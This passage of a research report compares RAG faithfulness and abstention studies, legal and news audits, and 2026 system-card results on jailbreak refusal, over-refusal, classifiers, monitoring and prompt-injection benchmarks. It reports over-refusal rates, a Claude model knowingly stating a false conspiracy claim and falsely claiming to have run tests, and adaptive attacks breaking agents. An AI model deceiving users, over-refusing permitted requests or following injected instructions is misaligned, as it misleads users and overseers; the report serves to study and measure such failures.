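| Mistral 7B | 39% | 60% | 39% | 79% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24% | 58% | 25% | 74% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) had a large effect, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved the results by less than two points. Bi and colleagues argue that a model learns the intended behaviour better from the contrast between two answers than from one good example. But SFT had so little effect that the training may have been too light for a fair comparison.

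They also describe newer models as worse at following context. GPT-4o followed the false passage 12% of the time and gave the true fact 57% of the time. Whether this is a failure or a success depends on whether the user wants an answer from the documents or the truth.

To check for side effects, Bi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA before and after training. Accuracy at picking the single best answer changed by about two points at most, and they concluded that making the model more faithful to documents did not reduce its factual knowledge. But TruthfulQA supplies no documents, so it doesn't test how the trained models treat a retrieved page that is wrong. Every training passage contained a falsehood, and the model was rewarded for repeating it. For the shoe question, such training should make the model less likely to answer 28 days when it has the current page, but more likely to repeat 60 days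 when it has the old one. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the method widely in ordinary RAG.

*FaithfulRAG* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier methods, saying that they make models rely less stubbornly on memory but also lead them to accept flawed documents blindly. It instead has the model write out what it knows and compare this with the document fact by fact. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still trains models to follow the context, but replaces preference labels with reinforcement learning on synthetic questions whose answers a rule can check. It reports gains on 11 tasks.

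Newer models still override documents. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reused Bi and colleagues' original and altered passages and told models to answer only from the text. Gemma 4 31B gave the passage's answer 85% of the time with the original passages and 42% with the altered ones. With the altered passages, it abstained 13% of the time and gave some other answer 45% of the time, probably in most cases the fact it remembered.

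### How far to trust the documents

Whether a model should side with its documents depends on how often they are right. Pham and Tran express this as a formula. They score a method by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. If a share $\pi$ of the documents is right, a method that handles every deployment the same way scores

$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S(1)+(1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score with right documents and $S(0)$ its score with wrong ones.

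GRACE tests a model on the same question with correct facts, with a key fact missing, with false facts, and with correct and false facts together. With a Qwen3.5 model, methods that followed the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were correct and between −57 and −74 when they were false. One method that relied more on memory scored 40 with correct facts and −8 with false ones.

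A document-following method that scores 70 when its documents are right and −60 when they are wrong averages 57 if 90% of documents are right, compared with about 35 for the memory-based method. If only half are right, it averages 5 and the memory-based method averages 16. The two are equal when about 63% of documents are right. Preference training that fixes how far a model trusts its documents therefore builds in an assumption about how often they are right. That assumption may suit a shop with well-kept pages but fail on the open web.

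AdaCAD, a method that changes how the model picks its words, gives a retrieved document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. This doesn't reliably prevent wrong answers, because the document and the model disagreed about as much when the model's own answer was right as when it was wrong. When Llama 3.1 8B could answer a question from memory but the document contained false facts, it answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20% without it, where it mostly abstained.

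Pham and Tran's own system has the model write notes of what it knows, attaches a confidence to each, and lets the developer set $\pi$. With Qwen, it scored 45.3 overall, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. For their main results, they set $\pi$ to the true share of correct documents, which a developer would have to estimate in practice. The system also did not help on questions where the model lacked the knowledge to correct the document.

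### Abstaining when the documents lack the answer

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) started with questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text. They then had language models damage the question or the text in 176 ways, such as removing a chief executive's name, giving two different revenue figures, or asking about a company division that doesn't exist. The tested model had to answer or choose a code for the reason it couldn't. Some edits were mild enough that it was still expected to answer.

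With a single document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, correctly abstained in 73.0% of the cases that called for it. With several documents, it did so in only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, in 47.4%. A model that abstains for the wrong reason gets no credit, so DeepSeek-R1 may have abstained in some of the other 52.6% too. GPT-4o abstained too often with single documents. It answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but abstained on more than 60% of those it could have answered.

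RefusalBench also contains one of the few comparisons of the same models before and after preference training. At every size of OLMo 2, an open model family, the DPO version abstained correctly more often than the SFT version, and 3.4 times as often at 7 billion parameters. DPO made the model worse at answering only at that size, so part of the gain there may come from abstaining more in general. Even after DPO, the largest OLMo abstained correctly only 19.3% of the time. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that preference training always pushes models towards answering.

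Zhang and colleagues tested 39 open models from seven families. They asked each question twice, once with text that contains the answer and once with nearly the same text minus the key information, which makes their study easier to interpret. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

| Model (2026) | Answers without the evidence | Abstains despite the evidence | Gets both versions right |
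|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 17% | 9% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23% | 7% | 58% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 17% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 28% | 6% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 57% | 2% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 9% | 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12% | 48% | 32% |

By these averages, 34 of the 39 models (the paper reports 35) answered when they should have abstained more often than they abstained when they should have answered. Zhang and colleagues also tested twelve Qwen models with reasoning on and off. Turning it on increased unsupported answers in ten of them, though the best model in the study was one of the two exceptions. The team suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a cause, which fits the hallucination tax described earlier. But switching reasoning on and off in a finished model can't show which training step was responsible.

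Some of the unsupported answers were correct because the model had learned the fact in training. Zhang and colleagues count these as errors, and found that larger models in most families made more of them. Users of a general assistant may want it to add true facts that the retrieved documents lack, but a shop's customers don't want its assistant to give them another shop's returns policy.

The internal signal described earlier, that a question has no answer, also appears when a supporting document is missing. Nguyen and colleagues tested a 9B Qwen model on pairs of questions of this kind, one answerable and one not. In 91% of pairs, the model leaned more towards answering the answerable question.

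### Training with and without the evidence

Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach models when to abstain. If the text lacked the answer, the model received a reward of 1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. If the text contained the answer, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining.

Suppose the model thinks there is a chance $s$ that the text contains the answer, and a chance $c$ that it would then answer correctly. Answering has the higher expected reward if

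$$s>\frac{2}{3+c}$$

The model should answer if $s$ is above 50% when $c$ is 1, or above 67% when $c$ is 0. So even a model that expects to misread the text should answer once it is fairly sure the evidence is there. The reward mainly trains the model to judge whether the text contains the evidence, rather than its own ability to read the text correctly.

What the model learned depended heavily on the examples. In two runs, the researchers took the examples with evidence from one kind of question and the examples without evidence from another. In a third, they included every question both with and without evidence.

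| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on | Several-fact questions: answers without evidence | Several-fact: abstains despite evidence | One-fact questions: answers without evidence | One-fact: abstains despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57% | 7% | 45% | 6% |
| Evidence only with several-fact questions | 63% | 3% | 1% | 62% |
| Evidence only with one-fact questions | 3% | 96% | 83% | 1% |
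| Both versions of every question | 18% | 11% | 14% | 8% |

In the middle two rows, the model seems to have learned to recognise the kind of question and ignore the evidence, a shortcut that the hallucination tax study could not rule out. When training included both versions of every question, Llama got both versions right on 61% of several-fact questions, up from 30%, and on 75% of one-fact questions, up from 40%. A larger share of answerable examples led to more unsupported answers, and a larger share of unanswerable ones led to needless abstention.

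The gains also carried over to Bi and colleagues' passages, which were not in the training data. But the researchers created the training and test texts with similar edits, so the models may do less well on the irregular gaps that a real retriever leaves. They did not report jailbreak tests. Neither they nor Muhamed and colleagues used a live retriever, so neither study gives an error rate for a whole product.

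### Legal research tools

The best-known audit of RAG products is *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Yale. In 2024 they put just over 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval. The set included ordinary research questions, questions about recent changes in the law and questions with false premises. People graded every answer. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. Answers that were evasive or had no sources counted as incomplete.

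| Tool (2024) | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | – | 43% |

Lexis and Practical Law had the same overall hallucination rate, but more than 60% of Practical Law's answers were incomplete. Of its complete answers, over two in five contained a hallucination, compared with about one in five for Lexis. Practical Law's narrower document collection, which doesn't cover all case law, may be part of the reason.

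The errors included several kinds seen in the shoe example. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Westlaw's tool attributed a statement to the federal bankruptcy rules that does not appear in them. When asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage, Practical Law's tool gave reasons, although she had voted with the majority. The researchers list agreeing with a user's mistakes as one cause of hallucination.

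All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which suggests that retrieval helped. The test is a poor guide to how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult questions and the companies have since changed their products.

### News answers from AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025. According to a Greek news report, Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

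They found significant problems in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems affected 31% and accuracy problems 20%, so at least 6% had both. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The 45% includes true answers with missing or misleading sources, so it is not a hallucination rate. The 20% is the closest figure to a rate of false answers. The graders also worked for organisations with an interest in how assistants use their journalism. The EBU now campaigns for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of news answers and was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Developers have since replaced the underlying models, so the figures don't describe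 today's assistants.

*Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, shows how much the choice of sources differs between products, though it did not grade accuracy. The BBC never appeared as a source in the news answers collected from ChatGPT and Gemini, partly because it has tried to block AI companies from its content. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5% of news queries, and Perplexity used it for 36%. ChatGPT used the Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers.

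### Why an audit can't separate retrieval from alignment

An auditor sees the question, the answer and its links, but usually not the search queries, the passages given to the model or the system prompt. A false answer can therefore have several explanations.

Reporter.gr gives three examples from the EBU audit. Copilot reported the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections, leaving out the vote of May 2025. It may have retrieved old pages, or retrieved new ones and answered from memory. Gemini denied that two astronauts had been stuck on the International Space Station and called the idea a misinterpretation. It may have found a page that supported this, or training may have made it too quick to correct users. Perplexity claimed that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had published nothing about accusations that Elon Musk made a Nazi salute, although RTP had. The search probably missed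 those articles, but a better-trained model would have replied only that it had not found any.

In the Perplexity case, both the retriever and the model failed. Suppose an auditor finds 20 false answers among 100 and learns from the company's logs that the right page was missing in 12 of the 20. Either a better retriever or training the model to abstain could have prevented those 12 errors, so it makes no sense to ask what share of them was "due to retrieval".

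To measure the effect of preference training, the developer would have to save the exact prompts and documents and run them through the model from before and after that training. Running them again with the right page added would show how much a better retriever could help. An outside auditor can't run either test on a closed product. Comparing two products doesn't help either, because they differ in their models, retrievers, prompts and licences.

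### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A customer who relies on a chatbot's false answer doesn't need to know which part of the system caused the error. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the journey. Air Canada refused his claim, and he took the company to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

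Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt, and that he could have found the correct policy through the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

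The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and given the date, the chatbot may not have used a large language model. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. The case suggests that linking to the right document is no defence for a company whose assistant contradicts that document.

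## How do assistants in production perform in 2026?

In OpenAI's tests, its GPT-6 models resist far more jailbreaks than the models they replaced. Anthropic's latest Claude models give harmful answers to plain requests slightly more often than some earlier ones, although the instructions in Anthropic's chat product more than offset this increase for Claude Fable 5.1. Outside testers find large differences between developers' assistants, especially in how well they resist instructions hidden in web pages and emails. These results don't show how much preference training contributed, because developers change several things at once with each release.

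### Jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed by two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Refuses unsafe help (2026) | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
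|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, such as classifiers, so they measure the models and not what a ChatGPT user could obtain.

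The two older models scored low partly because the test prompts target the weaknesses of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had instructed the attacker models to jailbreak those models. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI says these scores don't represent ordinary use, and the jump from 5.8% to 97.3% probably exaggerates the general difference between the models.

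Astra's own scores are more informative, because half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The published rates combine the two halves, but they still allow us to calculate Astra's highest possible failure rate on the unfamiliar attacker's prompts. Astra failed on 8.5% of all cybersecurity prompts, so even if every failure was on a prompt from the unfamiliar attacker, it failed on at most 17% of that attacker's prompts. For severe biology prompts, the maximum is 3.6%. Astra's resistance therefore extends beyond the attacker it trained against, though the two attackers may have shared some methods.

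OpenAI also ran a multi-turn test with adaptive attackers. If an attacker gets 100 attempts, the model passes only if it gives unsafe help in none of them. This standard is strict because even a rare failure becomes likely over many attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models and that these attackers were quite different from the ones in training. This result is stronger evidence of general resistance than the static test, although OpenAI built both the attackers and the model.

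A model can also pass jailbreak tests by refusing too much. OpenAI says this may explain some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores. OpenAI's separate biology tests, also run without production safeguards, include harmless requests.

| Biology requests (2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe response | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Dual-use: safe response | 91.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
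| Harmless: no over-refusal | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

Astra gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of severe biology requests, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its over-refusal rate on biology requests was twice as high, at 2.2% compared with 1.1%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. Both claims may be true overall, but the second isn't true of these biology requests.

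### Claude with and without a system prompt

Anthropic released one model in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results for straightforward harmful requests and for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested its models without a system prompt, as a developer might use them through its programming interface (API), and with the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product. It ran both tests without classifiers.

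| Claude model (2026) | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers to about a tenth and caused few extra refusals. Both tests used the same weights, so the improvement did not come from further training. A company that builds its own assistant on the API gets this benefit only if it writes similar instructions.

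Anthropic's figures can't be compared with Astra's scores on the static jailbreak set, because Anthropic sent plain requests and OpenAI sent attacks.

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers most often of the four models. Most of its gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injection but then gave specific details about injecting more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of those it marked as harmful discouraged drug use. Anthropic had also found that Opus 5's answers were too long and detailed in some conversations about reducing harm. Training a model to help partially instead of refusing outright may produce more borderline answers like these.

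Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports a similar pattern. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. As a coding and computer agent, it helped with legitimate security tasks most often of the models compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic had found the opposite change in Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless requests more often.

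Anthropic's multi-turn tests use another Claude model to play a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set. It was also slightly more willing to play an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic exercise. The system prompt reduced these problems but did not remove them.

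### Classifiers in the product

A system prompt works only if the model follows it, whereas a classifier can stop a harmful exchange after the model has started to comply. Fable 5.1's protection against misuse for hacking has two stages. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The system then uses both the probe's result and the language model's assessment to decide whether to block the conversation.

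Using two stages saves computing power. Suppose the second model needs as much computing power as the assistant. Checking every message with it would double the total, but if the probe forwards only 3% of messages, the second model adds about 3%.

In most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired so consistently on tests of hacking ability that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also hired outside testers to look for ways around the safeguards:

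- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did produce one, but with help from a weaker model, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could be used as a weapon.
- Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran an automated attacker on 200 questions. It got useful information for two, both on subjects with legitimate as well as harmful uses.

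These are good results for the product, but they don't show how the model would have performed without its classifiers. Anthropic says jailbreaking its cyber safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

False blocks are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. A developer that wants to catch more attacks usually has to accept more false blocks. Anthropic accepted more with Fable 5.1, whose cyber classifiers wrongly block more requests than Opus 5's, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 but describes that margin as temporary.

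If blocked requests are sent to an older model, a user whose request was wrongly blocked gets a weaker answer instead of no answer. But the older model can be less well aligned. Anthropic found small declines on several measures when it ran its general audit of behaviour with these fallbacks switched on.

OpenAI checks all of Astra's tool use outside the company for signs that the model is exceeding its authority, and says this takes significant computing power. These checks are aimed more at the model's own misconduct than at jailbreaks, but monitoring for jailbreaks also takes extra computing power because another system has to read what the assistant does.

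Some safeguards also depend on training. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, similarly describes model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts of a single layered defence.

### Hidden instructions in web pages and emails

Retrieval and tools also expose an assistant to indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model.

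The main outside test is Gray Swan's benchmark, developed with model developers, the UK government's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. The attacks come from public competitions and are meant to make an agent leak data, destroy files or spend money. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike OpenAI's jailbreak tests, this one used a version of Astra with its safeguards enabled.

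Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives these results from the same benchmark:

| At least one successful attack (2026) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another developer in Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gemini's rate is roughly comparable with Astra's 8.5%. OpenAI reports results on 1,810 attacks and Anthropic on 1,804, both sets from early 2026, but the safeguards differed. Anthropic's blocking classifiers were on, but its special defences against injection were off. Astra's rate is probably lower than Gemini's, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

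The classifiers sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to Opus 4.8, including about half of the coding runs. This rerouting doesn't seem to explain the low attack success rate, since attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that Opus 4.8 handled and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled. But the overall result partly reflects Opus 4.8, an older model.

Results from different editions of the benchmark can't be compared. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, while the later card gives 4.8%. Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks between the two. Competitions also make some models look worse than others, because entrants tailor attacks to the models they face. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets in those competitions.

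An adaptive attacker was much more successful. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Anthropic tested the models with reasoning on, both with and without probes that check incoming text for injected instructions.

| Coding scenarios (2026) | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
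|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the attacker still broke 18 scenarios because one success in 200 attempts was enough to break a scenario. Fable 5.1 was the most robust Claude model on the benchmark but did much worse than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in this test, so neither test alone can establish which model is safest. The attacker had an unusual advantage because it trained on the exact scenarios in the test. A real attacker rarely knows how a target is set up, and repeated attempts risk detection.

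OpenAI tested "dots", agents that run on Astra and handle a user's email continuously, in 100 simulated runs. The agents received 50,000 emails, of which 16,600 were attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. No failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% per run. In OpenAI's manual tests, attackers found some weaknesses, but exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

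### Factual errors

OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. It measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is much less likely to repeat the flagged one, especially when it spends little time reasoning. These error rates don't represent everyday use, because OpenAI chose conversations where hallucination was likely.

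The choice of cases can also favour a new model. Suppose two models each get 10% of all questions wrong, but mostly different ones. Testers collect questions that the first model got wrong and ask both models again. If the first model gets 60% of them wrong again and the second gets its usual 10% wrong, the first appears to make six times as many errors, although the two are equally accurate overall. This would affect OpenAI's comparison to the extent that the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol or similar models.

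Another OpenAI test is closer to the problem of missing documents. It gives a model a task that needs a web search, but with a broken search tool, and measures how often the final answer fails to mention that the tool didn't work. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 77.8% of cases and Astra in 1.6%. OpenAI left out the instructions it normally uses to prevent this kind of deception, so the difference comes from the models. Like the abstention training described earlier, the test concerns whether a model admits that it lacks evidence, but a broken tool is easier to notice than a retrieved page that doesn't quite answer the question.

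Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public questions from AA-Omniscience, which is scored from −100 to 100 by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, scored lower, at 46, on the newer version of the test, perhaps largely because that version leaves out the easiest questions.

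Models sometimes make false statements that they seem to recognise as false, so these are not hallucinations. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt told it to promote a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, it sometimes noted in its reasoning that the claim was untrue but complied because it judged the harm to be low. An early version also told a user that one of its two game strategies had won in test runs, although it could not run code. When an interpretability tool translated the model's internal activations into words, the resulting text described the model as inventing the experiment. A single case proves little, but it suggests that better knowledge alone wouldn't have prevented the false statement.

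### Gray Swan's public tracker

Most published results come from developers, who choose which tests to report. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* applies the same private benchmarks to models from many developers, and by November 2026 it covered 78. Two of the benchmarks use jailbreaks to ask for help with chemical and biological weapons, in single messages and longer conversations. In the chemical test, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model in OpenAI's card, and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini's rate in the biological test was 6.2%.

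If attempts were independent and every request equally difficult, an attacker making 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in the chemical test and 59% against Gemini 4 Neon. The real figures could be lower if successes are concentrated in a few requests, or higher if attackers learn from failure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's finding that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

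Google's models did better on hidden instructions. iAfrica reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Two of the weakest results were 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. This matters most to companies that run open-weight models themselves, because they have to supply any further safeguards.

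Gray Swan says it funds its public tests independently and controls the findings, though it also does paid work for AI developers, including the tests of Fable 5.1. Its results are a better basis for comparing companies than figures from different system cards, but they don't show why one model does better than another.

### Why releases can't isolate the effect of alignment

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the pretraining data, how it grades answers during reinforcement learning, and the training against jailbreaks. Astra is also more capable, and a more capable model may recognise a disguised request more easily even with the same preference training. An improvement from one release to the next therefore combines several effects.

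The invented figures below show the problem. The developer has released only two of the four possible models.

| Jailbreak success rate | Old alignment training | New alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, scale and reasoning | 20% (released) | unknown |
| New data, scale and reasoning | unknown | 4% (released) |

If the old model with the new alignment training had a rate of 5%, the training could account for nearly all of the improvement. If that model's rate were 18%, the training would have done little by itself. Comparing the two released models isn't enough to tell which case is true.

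Even all four results wouldn't show the effect of preference training alone, because alignment training also includes supervised examples, automated attacks and other rewards. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after the preference step, but these developers don't publish a version from before alignment.

Anthropic uses "helpful-only" models, which have had reduced harmlessness training, internally to measure what a model could do for a malicious user. On two simulated political influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused to take part. This is much better evidence of training's effect than a comparison of two releases, because both versions come from the same model. But it covers only two plainly harmful tasks, with no jailbreaks. Anthropic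 could add to this evidence by running its jailbreak and factuality tests on both versions and publishing the results.

Outside testers can't easily fill the gap. For security reasons, Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on. The results are closer to what users experience, but testers can't measure the model's own resistance to jailbreaks.

The tests change between releases too. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models did too well on them, and it warns against comparing scores from different system cards. It first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed its broken-search test 10 times as often as Astra, but the rates it published after slightly updating the test differ by a factor of almost 50. Gray Swan also found that Claude models had been able to reason in some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking".

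The model behind a product name can also change. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a new safety report on an update to the two models, on October 7, 15 days after first releasing them. Comparing results therefore requires the test date as well as the model name.
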